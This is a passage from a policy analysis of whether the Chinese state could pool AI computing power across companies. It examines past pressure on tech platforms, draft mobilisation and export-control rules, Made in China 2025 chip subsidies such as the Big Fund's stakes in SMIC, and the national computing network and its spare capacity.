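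The closest case to directed sharing came a few months later. After Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity", Tencent doubled its pledge for social programmes to 100 billion yuan, and Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025. No law required either company to give a particular amount. This is good evidence that large Chinese companies will make nominally voluntary offers of resources when they fear regulators.

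The companies kept a lot of control over the money, though. Alibaba's plan included investment in technology and support for small businesses, some of which it might have paid for anyway. A company under pressure to share compute could similarly count free credits for its own cloud customers as a contribution to the national effort. Officials would need a detailed view of its servers to distinguish this from real sharing.

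Beijing also changed course after technology shares fell sharply. From 2022, as economic growth slowed, the leadership promised more support for platform companies. Regulators concluded the main investigation of Ant in July 2023 with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. Over those years they had stopped a listing, changed business practices and collected large sums, but they had not made Alibaba and Tencent operate each other's infrastructure.

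### What could hold officials back

Customer contracts would be the first problem. Alibaba and Tencent rent servers to banks, carmakers and public bodies, some of which have influential connections. If the government issued a formal order, a cloud company could argue that events beyond its control prevented it from serving its customers. That defence would be weaker if the company had only an oral request that no official would confirm. Companies may therefore want a written order when officials would rather not issue one.

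Foreign investors are a weaker protection. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and it might have to explain a large loss of cloud capacity to shareholders there. But foreign companies and joint ventures in China are not exempt from mobilisation, as Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, points out in the Deutsche Welle article on 聯合新聞網. Beijing has also been willing to let foreign shareholders lose money. Regulators opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing in 2021, and Didi left that exchange a year later. Treating investors in AI companies the same way would make it harder for those companies to raise more money later.

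Quiet non-compliance may be the main practical obstacle. A company can claim that its machines are busy, offer its oldest chips or take months to connect them. The draft Mobilization Law seems designed to deal with this sort of behaviour. It provides for fines on companies that delay survey data, refuse to provide it or falsify it, and do not correct the problem in time, but fines help only when officials can recognise a false answer.

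Different parts of the state also have competing interests. Cities want to keep compute for their own start-ups. The NDRC, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration each have power over the companies, and a chief executive might be able to use one against another. An order from the top leadership would settle most of these disputes, but not every argument about which cluster was really full.

### Chips in other countries

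Chinese requisition law doesn't apply abroad, where Chinese users rent more than a third of the compute available to them, by ChinaTalk's count. Beijing can still press the Chinese companies that rent this compute to share it. But if the lease forbids subletting, the foreign operator would have to agree, and it might worry about losing its own access to American chips.

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft concerns technology that leaves China and does not give officials the power to decide who uses a Chinese company's servers in another country.

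China's planned export controls would give the state a say over which AI models companies run on foreign servers. Putting a covered model on those servers would count as an export and need a licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, as would giving foreign customers access to a model through an app or online service. A company that owned the foreign infrastructure could qualify for automatic licensing.

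That last provision might favour Alibaba, which has its own data centres abroad, over a start-up that rents from a foreign operator. Refusing licences could also push a lab to run its best models inside China, where Beijing has more control. But the main proposal is still a draft, and only a temporary registration requirement for exports of the listed technologies has taken effect.

American rules also make foreign capacity harder to pool. The BIS rule of 19 November counts sites together if they work as one pool, so combining several companies' rented chips could take them over the licensing threshold. ByteDance would also lose the exemption for recommender systems on any chips it moved to another lab's training run.

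### Command or bargain

One of two common views of how much the law matters here is that a determined leadership can do what it likes and write the law afterwards. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out that Chinese courts have no meaningful independence from the Party, and that national laws often codify what local officials already do. If that is right, the lack of a law clearly letting a ministry lend Alibaba's chips to DeepSeek would do little to protect Alibaba.

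Cheng and Lim find a more cooperative relationship, in which local governments mostly use money to bring AI companies into line with national goals, and the companies help shape the rules that govern them. Their evidence includes company charters, contracts and policy documents, which show formal rights but are poor evidence of informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister. They acknowledge that public information does not reveal every channel of influence. Most of their evidence also comes from years when Beijing wanted AI companies to grow and had no reason to take their chips.

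The platform campaign is strong evidence that these companies cannot defy the leadership for long, but weaker evidence that the leadership can get compute from them without giving much in return. A regulator can stop a listing with a letter, but a training run on another company's cluster needs that company's engineers every day, and engineers who resent the work can do it badly in many ways. Even if Beijing started with a threat, it would probably end up offering contracts, chip approvals or cheap electricity in exchange for serious cooperation.

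A company's resistance would also depend on how much computing power the state wanted. Alibaba might agree to share 5 percent of its chips for a few months to stay on good terms with a ministry. Losing half its chips would damage ByteDance's main business, and the company would probably appeal to anyone in the leadership who would listen. In a war over Taiwan, its objections would matter much less, and the Mobilization Law would give the state the legal basis it otherwise lacks. But the armed forces would want the servers for themselves, so a lab might have to wait to train its next model.

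## What the chip subsidies of Made in China 2025 show

Paying companies to cooperate would be familiar to Chinese officials, who have subsidised the country's chip industry for more than a decade. Those subsidies are therefore the natural precedent for a state effort to concentrate compute.

Made in China 2025 is a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2015 to upgrade ten manufacturing sectors, including information technology, ships and robots. The plan was at first meant to keep growth from stalling before China became rich, according to *Made in China 2025*, a commentary from the German research institute MERICS (Mischer 2025). Self-reliance became the main aim after the United States began restricting Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. For chips, the plan set a target of 40 percent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to Tiffert's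 (2023) history of Chinese chip policy. The Chinese government stopped using the plan's name within a few years because it alarmed the United States and the European Union, but the spending continued.

### How the money reached chipmakers

The best-known channel is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". It buys shares in chip companies and their factories, so it can later sell the shares and reinvest the money. Its three phases were 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The total, about 687 billion yuan, is registered capital, which shareholders have committed, but the fund may not have spent all of it.

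Most of the big shareholders belong to the state. The finance ministry holds 36 percent of the first phase, the national tobacco company 11 percent and China Mobile 5 percent, according to the chipmaker SMIC's January 2026 document for shareholders, *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction*. In the third phase, the ministry's share is only 17 percent, and five large state banks contributed about 6 percent each, according to Reuters' *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). Beijing can evidently raise money for chips from state companies in other industries, such as tobacco and banking.

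Local governments and other state companies have their own funds. In 2021, a Shenzhen government fund agreed to invest with SMIC in a $2.35 billion plant (Cheng and Ma, 2021). The state-owned insurer China Life is setting up a chip fund of about $737 million (Feng, 2026).

The government also gives up tax revenue. Tiffert lists tax relief in the State Council's chip guideline of 2014, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes broader incentives from August 2020. Under the 2020 rules, a plant that makes chips at 28 nanometres or below can be exempt from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips. Companies that use Chinese tools in their production lines can get purchase subsidies of up to 15 percent, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*, and they must buy at least half the equipment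 for new lines from domestic makers.

Cheap finance is harder to measure, because a loan or a share purchase is a subsidy only to the extent that a private investor would have demanded a higher return. In *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019), the OECD estimated these subsidies for 21 large chip companies from 2014 to 2018 and found that most of the below-market government equity went to the four Chinese companies in the sample. Bank lending has grown since then. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that some major banks aim to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent.

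### From the Big Fund to a factory in Shanghai

The Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. In January 2018, SMIC announced that the Big Fund would pay $946.5 million for 27 percent of SMSC, SMIC's subsidiary for advanced chips in Shanghai, and that a Shanghai fund would pay $800 million for 22.9 percent (Yang (2018), in *Government Cash Fires Up Chinese Chipmaker's New Plant*). SMIC said the money would speed up advanced production and relieve it of much of the investment and depreciation. Sharing depreciation helps because a new chip plant loses book value quickly, often before it earns enough to cover the loss.

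By 2020, SMSC could process 6,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month. Huawei was by then moving production from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, to SMIC as American restrictions tightened, according to Chinascope. The second phase of the Big Fund invested $1.5 billion and a second Shanghai fund invested $750 million to raise capacity to 35,000 wafers a month (Zhang and Mo (2020), in *China Chipmaker SMIC Raises $2.25 Billion From State-Owned Funds*). The Big Fund's third phase joined a December 2025 agreement, which SMIC's announcement sets out in detail.

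| SMSC after each agreement | January 2018 | May 2020 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capital | $3.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| SMIC's share | 50.1% | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| Big Fund, all phases | 27.0% | 37.6% | 32.6% |
| Shanghai chip funds | 22.9% | 23.8% | 19.2% |
| Other investors | None | None | 6.6% |

The Big Fund and the Shanghai funds thus own 52 percent of a plant that SMIC runs. They added equipment to it in each round, and no other chipmaker had to give up a machine.

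The Big Fund also expects to get its money back. It had sold some SMIC shares on the market years earlier, which analysts called normal for a fund with its investment horizon, according to Pan, a reporter for the South China Morning Post. In June 2026, it exchanged its 32 percent stake in an older SMIC plant in Beijing for new SMIC shares and became the company's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The two sides valued the new shares at 26.5 billion yuan, but the shares were worth about 41 billion at the market price on the day the deal was first agreed.

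TrendForce, a market research firm, sees the Beijing purchase and the new money for Shanghai as parts of one plan. SMIC gained all the profits of the mature Beijing plant, while state investors took on more of the cost of the Shanghai plant, which still needed heavy spending.

### Results against the targets

China missed its 2020 target by a wide margin. In 2019, factories in China made 15.7 percent of the chips the country bought, by value, and companies headquartered there made 6.1 percent (South China Morning Post, *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target*, 2020). Foreign companies with plants in China accounted for the difference. In 2020, these companies included Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC (Evertiq, 2021).

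Evidence on the 2025 target is thinner. FAB·BOOK, an unsigned online book, estimates that self-sufficiency had reached roughly 30 percent by 2024. The estimate deserves little trust, because the book also claims that foreign factories still made all chips at 7 nanometres and below, when SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones by 2023. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast of 66 percent self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035. If that is right, the most important part of the industry will still be below the 70 percent target ten years after the deadline.

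Some narrower measures look much better. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment at the end of 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier and above the target of 30, VietNamNet reports. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips and Huawei 572,000. Export controls had held back Nvidia's sales, however, and shipment counts don't measure how much computing power each company supplied.

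SMIC is a relative success. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Its Beijing plant has also outgrown the original goal of 35,000 wafers a month given in Design & Reuse's *SMIC Announced the Establishment of a Joint Venture in Beijing*. Caixin Global (2025) puts the plant's capacity at more than 70,000. The plant made a profit of 1.7 billion yuan in 2024.

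It is hard to know how much of this the subsidies achieved, because American controls also pushed Chinese customers towards SMIC and the AI boom raised demand for almost every kind of chip. Chinese chip designers owe a good deal of their success to foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware points out that before the controls tightened, they could use American design software and have TSMC make their chips on the same production lines as Nvidia's.

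### A failed plant and a corrupt fund

The Wuhan foundry HSMC is the most notorious failure. Its founders announced a 128 billion yuan ($19 billion) plant in 2017 and later hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, to run it. A district government in Wuhan put in money, but the private investors who were supposed to own 90 percent of the company had no record in chipmaking and did not pay for their stake. HSMC bought an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits on wafers, and soon used it as collateral for a bank loan.

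In 2020, the district admitted that the project was badly short of money. It took over HSMC, and the company dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021 without having brought a chip to market. According to the district, investment had reached about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019.

Local politics helps explain why nobody stopped HSMC earlier. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how provincial and city officials win promotion through visible achievements in sectors that Beijing favours. Announcing a huge chip plant is such an achievement, and the official may have moved on by the time the plant fails.

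There was also corruption at the centre. In the summer of 2022, China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of several people who had run the Big Fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that manages it. Investigators also pursued Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, an indebted chip conglomerate whose businesses the fund had backed. A court gave him a suspended death sentence in 2025. The government founded the fund's third and largest phase two years after the investigations began, despite what Pan calls a "track record of corruption".

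### What economists have measured

SMIC's profits can't show what would have happened without state money. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur tried to answer that question for shipbuilding in *China's Industrial Policy* (2019). Shipbuilding is on the 2015 list too, though the support they studied began in 2006. They collected data on shipyards worldwide and estimated how far Chinese yards' costs fell after 2006 for reasons other than market conditions. They treated that drop as the subsidy, then simulated the industry without it.

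The study estimated that the policy raised investment in Chinese shipbuilding by about 140 percent, raised China's share of the world market by about two-fifths, and more than doubled the rate at which new firms entered the industry. Many of the new firms were inefficient, so the industry became more fragmented and had more idle capacity. The study judged the subsidies for new entrants wasteful, but considered those for production and investment defensible if the goal was market share.

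*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) used data on Chinese listed firms from 2007 to 2018 and found that direct subsidies tended to go to less productive firms, whose productivity then grew more slowly after they received them. This is a correlation, and governments may have been propping up struggling employers. But the study also found no productivity gain from subsidies that officials had labelled as support for research and innovation.

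Neither study is about chips, and American export controls restrict what chipmakers can buy but not a shipyard's supply of steel. Both studies still show that Chinese subsidies can make an industry much larger without making it efficient. The shipbuilding study's finding about fragmentation matters more for pooling, because subsidies brought in many small producers when a few large ones would have been more useful.

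### What carries over to compute

The chip programme leaves little doubt that the state can raise capital. But Chinese AI developers are mainly short of chips. A government fund could pay for a very large data centre and still wait years for enough chips to fill it.

That shortage changes the effect of a subsidy. A subsidised shipyard could buy more steel without leaving its rivals short, but if the supply of AI chips is fixed for a year, a developer with state money can get more only by outbidding someone else. Beijing could therefore shift new chips towards a leading lab by paying for them, without giving any private company an order. To that extent, subsidies are a better precedent for pooling than they first appear, although they would leave existing clusters with their owners.

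Beijing's tolerance of wasted subsidies is a weaker guide to how it would treat wasted computing power. HSMC lost money, which the government could replace from the next budget, but a lab that left 50,000 scarce chips half idle would be wasting hardware that Beijing can't easily buy again. RAND already lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies as a form of waste in China's AI policy.

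Waste has also served a purpose in the chip programme. Mischer reports that at least 20 percent of industrial companies are losing money and that Beijing seems willing to accept this in the hope that one of many competitors will make a breakthrough. Pooling compute in one lab would mean relying on that lab instead, and its rivals would have fewer chips to find what it missed.

The state can choose a favourite, as its three rounds of investment in SMIC show. But SMIC was an easy choice because it was already the country's largest foundry. Officials would have more trouble choosing among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the others, and so far they have spread AI subsidies widely. American Affairs reports that the 60 billion yuan national AI fund requires provinces to contribute their own money, and that city compute vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the rental cost. Hangzhou's vouchers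 are worth up to $1.1 million each. This system gives many companies a little more compute, with no obvious way to give one company most of it.

The analogy with the chip programme is weakest where pooling would mean taking working assets from a rival. The programme's best-known takeovers involved companies that had already run out of money, as HSMC had. Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and a group of state-backed investors took it over two years later.

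Even a friendly transfer of a healthy plant took nine months to complete. SMIC already controlled the Beijing plant when it agreed to buy the rest in September 2025, and the sellers were all state-backed investors. An appraiser still had to value the plant, SMIC's other shareholders had to vote, and the two directors nominated by the Big Fund abstained from the board's decision. A ministry in a hurry could skip some of these steps, but that would depart from how the state has usually moved chip assets between companies.

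The chip programme is therefore good evidence that Beijing could build a large data centre, accept losses on it and let a chosen lab use it cheaply, if it could get the chips. It offers little evidence that Beijing could make AI companies share the computing power they already have, because the Big Fund paid for new machines and did not take working ones from SMIC's rivals.

Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, argues in the DigiChina forum that the government can do little more to speed up chip research but can directly improve how the country uses the hardware it has. Her argument is about sending work to underused data centres, so it applies mainly to spare capacity.

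### Huawei and its suppliers

Someone who expects the state to direct companies to share computing power could answer that subsidies are the wrong precedent. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and has since rebuilt much of its chip supply inside China with state support. Besides money, this required foundries, toolmakers and research institutes to work on the same problems, even though some of them compete with one another.

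There is evidence of such coordination, but its quality varies. The state's stakes in SMSC are public record. In December 2024, the US government put several Chinese chip plants on its trade blacklist and accused them of working with Huawei. A year later, Reuters reported that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across China in a secret effort to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which the most advanced chips require. That would be much closer to a national project than anything the Big Fund has done, but the report relies on anonymous sources.

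Most of these partners had something to gain. A toolmaker that helps Huawei wins a large customer and learns how to make better tools. But if Alibaba gave its chips to DeepSeek, it would strengthen a competitor and have less capacity for its own cloud customers. Coordination along a supply chain is therefore weak evidence that rivals would share a scarce resource, even under pressure from the same officials.

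SMIC's advanced production lines are a closer comparison, because Huawei and other Chinese designers of AI chips all need them and there isn't enough capacity for everyone. If officials told SMIC to serve Huawei first, another designer would lose chips it could have sold. In November 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, gave a commercial reason for a change in how the company divides its capacity. He said demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than demand overall.

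His explanation may be complete for Chinese customers as a group, but it doesn't cover how SMIC chooses among them. The Big Fund nominated two of the nine directors on SMIC's board and, with the Shanghai funds, owns most of SMSC, so officials could influence that choice without publishing an order. Finding out whether they did would require SMIC's order book or a complaint from a customer it turned away.

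## The national computing network and the sale of spare capacity

Chinese officials are trying to get more work out of existing chips through the national computing network, a programme to connect data centres across regions and schedule jobs among them. It grew out of a policy of moving data centres to places with cheap electricity, and since April 2026 it has ranked with the power grid and the water supply in the government's infrastructure plans. So far it consists of several overlapping marketplaces for rented compute, and official figures suggest that most of China's AI chips are not on them.

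### From western data centres to a national network

The government launched "East Data, West Compute" in February 2022 to process data from eastern China in the west. The project set up eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), and the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year.

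In May 2022, the government unveiled the China Computing Net (C2NET), which Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, runs with partners. Feng reports in *China's national computing power network accepts first provinces* that Guangdong, Sichuan and Guizhou were the first provinces to join, and that the network coordinated just over 3 EFLOPS at the time. If that figure measures 16-bit performance, it equals only about 3,000 H100s.

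The laboratory also builds its own machines. Xinhua's *强基赋能 夯实高质量发展底座* (2026) reports that the latest, Cloud Brain III, has reached 10 EFLOPS on Chinese chips. That is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s on the same assumption. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, still lists scheduling among the network's five main challenges, along with the supply of compute, network connections, data security and coordination with the power grid.

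MIIT, the industry ministry, has its own platform. In August 2025 the platform had branches in 10 provinces and municipalities, more than 100 providers and over 1,000 registered business users, according to Ma (2025), in *China builds platform to hone AI edge*. A year later, Xinhua reported that what appears to be the same platform had more than 200 providers and 10,000 business users, and was connecting regional platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions.

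At least three other schemes do similar work.

| Platform | Who is behind it | Reported size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Computing Net | Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners | 3 EFLOPS | 2023 |
| National computing service platform | MIIT | More than 200 providers | September 2026 |
| Computing Internet service platform | MIIT | 362 EFLOPS "gathered" | September 2026 |
| Trial and verification platform | Reported by the National Data Administration | 110 EFLOPS "schedulable" | End of 2025 |
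| National Supercomputing Internet | Science ministry, with the computer maker Sugon | 200,000 GPU cards in over 30 centres | June 2026 |

These figures should not be added together, because one data centre can appear on several platforms. "Gathered" may also mean only that a data centre has registered its machines, which could be busy all year. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres in May 2026 and called for "one national network" that brings scattered resources together, according to etnet's *丁薛祥調研算力網建設* (2026). His call suggests that no such network existed yet.

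### How a job gets from a user to a data centre

Suppose a company needs 64 chips for a week to adapt a model to its own data. On the National Supercomputing Internet, it can describe the job in ordinary language, and the system splits the work into tasks and finds matching capacity, according to CCTV's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026). On MIIT's marketplace, the customer instead picks from products listed by providers. They had listed over 2,000 by September 2026.

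The provider then has to confirm that the machines are free and agree on a price. Next, the customer sends its data, which can be slow over ordinary networks. In an article translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, the network scientist Liu Yunjie writes that losing more than 0.5 percent of data packets halves the efficiency of a transfer. The job then runs on the provider's machines, and the customer pays for 10,752 card-hours (64 chips for 168 hours).

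China is still working out how to meter computing use. On 4 December 2026, MIIT told data-centre companies to measure card-hours and other charges accurately and to set up procedures for disputes, according to IT之家's *云、算力、Token 等新兴业务快速演进，工信部规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作*. A national market needs these rules because a customer in Beijing can't easily check what a server in Gansu did.

Ma describes a healthcare company in Beijing that ran an AI task in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining servers would typically have cost over 2 million. Most of that saving comes from renting servers instead of buying them, and any cloud company rents out servers. A fair test would compare the Ningxia price with what Alibaba Cloud charges for the same work.

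Before signing a contract, either side can normally refuse a deal, the customer by rejecting the price and the owner by reporting that its machines are busy or never listing them. In June 2026, the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network and promised "market-based scheduling", according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). Li also acknowledged that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs.

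State-owned providers have less freedom in practice. If the NDRC asks China Mobile to take a job at a low price, the company's managers have to weigh the loss against their relationship with the government that appoints them, even if no platform rule mentions such requests.

### Whether private owners take part

Official reports give the number of providers on these platforms but seldom name them, so it is hard to know how many are private. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have a presence in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of over 200 billion yuan. But a company can build in a national hub for the cheap electricity and sell all its computing time through its own cloud instead of these platforms.

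Much of China's computing capacity appears to be outside the national network. At the end of September 2026, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI compute, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). The 362 EFLOPS on the Computing Internet platform were 14 percent of that, or less if they include ordinary servers. At the end of 2025, the trial platform could schedule even less, about 7 percent of the national total given in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Neither share measures private participation, because many state-owned machines are probably also missing from the platforms.

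A large private cloud has little reason to offer its best chips this way. Alibaba, for example, already has customers, salespeople and scheduling software, and listing its spare capacity would show officials how much it had. It might still list older chips that are hard to rent out. Smaller data-centre companies have more to gain because they struggle to find customers on their own.

AI developers may take part in the network mainly as customers. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026) reports that leading AI model companies use an undersea data centre near Shanghai for inference and other work.

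### What a compute voucher buys

Cities also bring customers to data centres with compute vouchers, which cover part of what a company pays to rent computing power. A voucher from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, is worth at most $1.1 million. If that covers half the bill, the company can rent $2.2 million of computing power, or about 125 H100s for a year at an assumed $2 an hour each. That is a big help to a start-up that adapts existing models, but a leading lab wants tens of thousands of chips for a single training run.

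Those who claim vouchers are often not AI labs. In Hubei province, the main applicants are in chip design, healthcare, technological innovation and animation, according to a provincial official cited by 聯合新聞網.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 supports government purchases of computing services and compute leasing, as Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's forum. This would suit a single lab better than vouchers. An agency could rent a large cluster from China Telecom and give all of this state-provided capacity to one lab. It would need only a budget and a willing state-owned company.

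### Why data centres stood idle

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's available capacity that does useful work. The usual estimate for China's idle data centres is 20 to 30 percent. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* gives this range, based on a Reuters report from July 2025. Tom's Hardware doesn't explain who measured it, how many sites it covers or whether it refers to AI chips or all servers, so it is better to treat the estimate as a rough figure for the struggling sites than as a national average.

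The evidence that local governments had built too much is firmer. More than 100 data-centre projects were cancelled over 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. The NDRC began reviewing projects more strictly, banned small computing facilities funded by local authorities, and wanted new sites to show purchase contracts and meet minimum utilisation.

Many local governments had expected state-owned companies and public agencies to rent capacity in the new data centres. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that these organisations have long preferred to run their own machines. Only about 28 percent of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, by one state-backed estimate, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. These expected customers were therefore buying scarce chips for their own small server rooms.

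Idle chips are also often unsuited to the software developers want to run. Software written for Nvidia's CUDA system does not run unchanged on Huawei's Ascend chips, which use a different system called CANN. A developer with a working Nvidia program may choose to wait for a busy Nvidia cluster rather than spend months adapting the program to an idle Huawei one.

The problem persisted in September 2026. Shi Tianhui, a co-founder of the software company Qingcheng Jizhi, said that domestic hardware was hard to use and inefficient, and that many customers had bought machines they struggled to run well (聯合新聞網's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高*). His company earns money by fixing such problems, but the complaint is common.

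Distance can rule out a data centre for some work because it delays data. Many western data centres missed the government's target of 20 milliseconds for sending data to users in the east, according to Tom's Hardware. The NDRC says every province could reach all eight hubs within that time by the end of 2025. If so, delay is now less of an obstacle to using distant sites. It never mattered much for training, which doesn't require instant replies.

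The glut may be shrinking quickly. CCTV reported at the end of October 2026 that builders in Zhongwei, a data-centre city in Ningxia, were working through the winter to meet a large rise in orders. Pan Helin, an MIIT adviser, expects China to run short of AI servers before 2030, though he also warns against duplicate building and idle capacity, according to 联合早报's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群* (2026). Estimates from mid-2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much spare compute Beijing could find now.

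CCTV also reports that scheduling raised utilisation across the National Supercomputing Internet from under 50 percent to full. No independent source has confirmed this, and low-value jobs can also keep chips busy. But if the claim is true, the platform has almost no spare capacity for a leading lab unless another user gives up computing time.

### The $295 billion plan

Beijing may build much of the network itself. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on connected data centres. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of them. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips.

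The network was meant to connect the country's scattered data centres by 2028. Sovereign debt and state investment funds would provide most of the money, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The funding total excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it was unclear how the network would work alongside their data centres.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who said the plan was at an early stage and could change. The sum, about $59 billion a year, is large for China but not by American standards. Large US technology companies had set aside $725 billion for 2026 alone, although Chinese data centres are generally cheaper to build.

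State operators would matter more for pooling than the size of the budget. A lab that wanted a whole cluster could get it from one state-owned company, without taking capacity from Alibaba or ByteDance. But the 80 percent rule would make this harder if the lab's software needed Nvidia chips.

### What Beijing has adopted since

By early December 2026, official announcements had confirmed the general direction of the plan Bloomberg described, but not its main terms.

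| What Bloomberg reported | What officials have announced |
|---|---|
| About $295 billion over five years | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of expected investment, mainly from enterprises |
| State telecom operators run most sites | Market forces "decisive" in construction |
| At least 80 percent domestic technology | More effort to adapt domestic chips |
| Connection by 2028 | A unified platform to monitor and schedule compute, in a plan that runs to 2030 |

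Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the NDRC announced the 4 trillion yuan figure in July. The figure is about twice Bloomberg's total, perhaps because it includes private spending. According to 刘's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), it is a forecast by unnamed "relevant institutions", not a budget. The word "enterprises" doesn't show whether the state or private companies will pay, because state-owned China Mobile is also an enterprise.

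MIIT's own plan for the communications industry, published on 7 September, aims to raise China's AI compute from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030 and to build clusters of 100,000 chips or more. It also calls for a single national market for computing services, and for rules on interconnection, service quality and responsibility for safe operation, according to CCTV News' *十万卡集群将越来越多，事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). Those rules will have to settle basic questions such as who pays when a job fails halfway.

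MIIT expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in all information infrastructure over the five years. That is less than the NDRC's figure for the computing network alone, so the two agencies must be counting different things. Neither figure can be treated as the cost of a national AI project without knowing what it includes.

In October, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council endorsed the network in broader economic guidelines (Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, 2026). A week later, Xi Jinping visited a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against disorderly expansion. On 26 November, MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC issued a joint plan. It supports clusters of more than 10,000 chips and calls for a unified national platform to monitor and schedule compute (Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation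 networks*).

The detailed plan that Bloomberg described may still be published. In August, the NDRC was drafting plans for each of the six infrastructure networks it oversees, according to 第一财经's *“六张网”建设加快推进，多地明确编制出台实施方案* (2026). Xinhua's survey of the published plans at the end of October quoted MIIT's industry plan on computing but mentioned no separate plan for the computing network. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* points out that coordinating so many departments is one of the programme's main difficulties.

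### What the network could become

The network is mostly used to trade spare capacity today, but the amount of state-provided capacity is growing. This includes Peng Cheng Laboratory's machines and state companies' new clusters, insofar as favoured users get cheap or priority access to them. State-provided capacity can grow quickly. The National Supercomputing Internet's Zhengzhou node opened in April 2026 with about 60,000 Chinese-made chips, and in August the state broadcaster reported a cluster of 100,000 there.

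State-provided capacity is the most likely way for the programme to help a leading lab. MIIT's target implies about 8,200 EFLOPS of new compute by 2030, equivalent to roughly 8 million H100s at 16-bit precision. Even if state-owned companies ran only a quarter of it, Beijing could offer one lab the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s and still have plenty left for others. This assumes that China can make or buy the chips and that the lab can use them.

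Directed sharing would require a bigger change, because private owners can currently stay out. Monitoring could make such sharing easier. The trial platform already monitors 1,129 facilities, and MIIT wants more automatic monitoring of how busy they are. Officials could use that information to challenge a company that claimed to have no spare capacity, though a company could keep its chips busy with unimportant work.

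In an October article in the Party journal Qiushi, Liu Yunjie proposes joining China's computing resources into "one immense supercomputer". Whether linked sites can train one model well is a separate technical problem. Even if they can, his proposal deals with cables and scheduling, and companies would keep their own researchers, models and plans. To make companies share computing power, Beijing would also need a rule that lets the platform run jobs on a private cluster against the owner's wishes. The NDRC has promised market-based scheduling, which suggests that Beijing is not planning such a rule.

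## Government decisions on who may buy which chips

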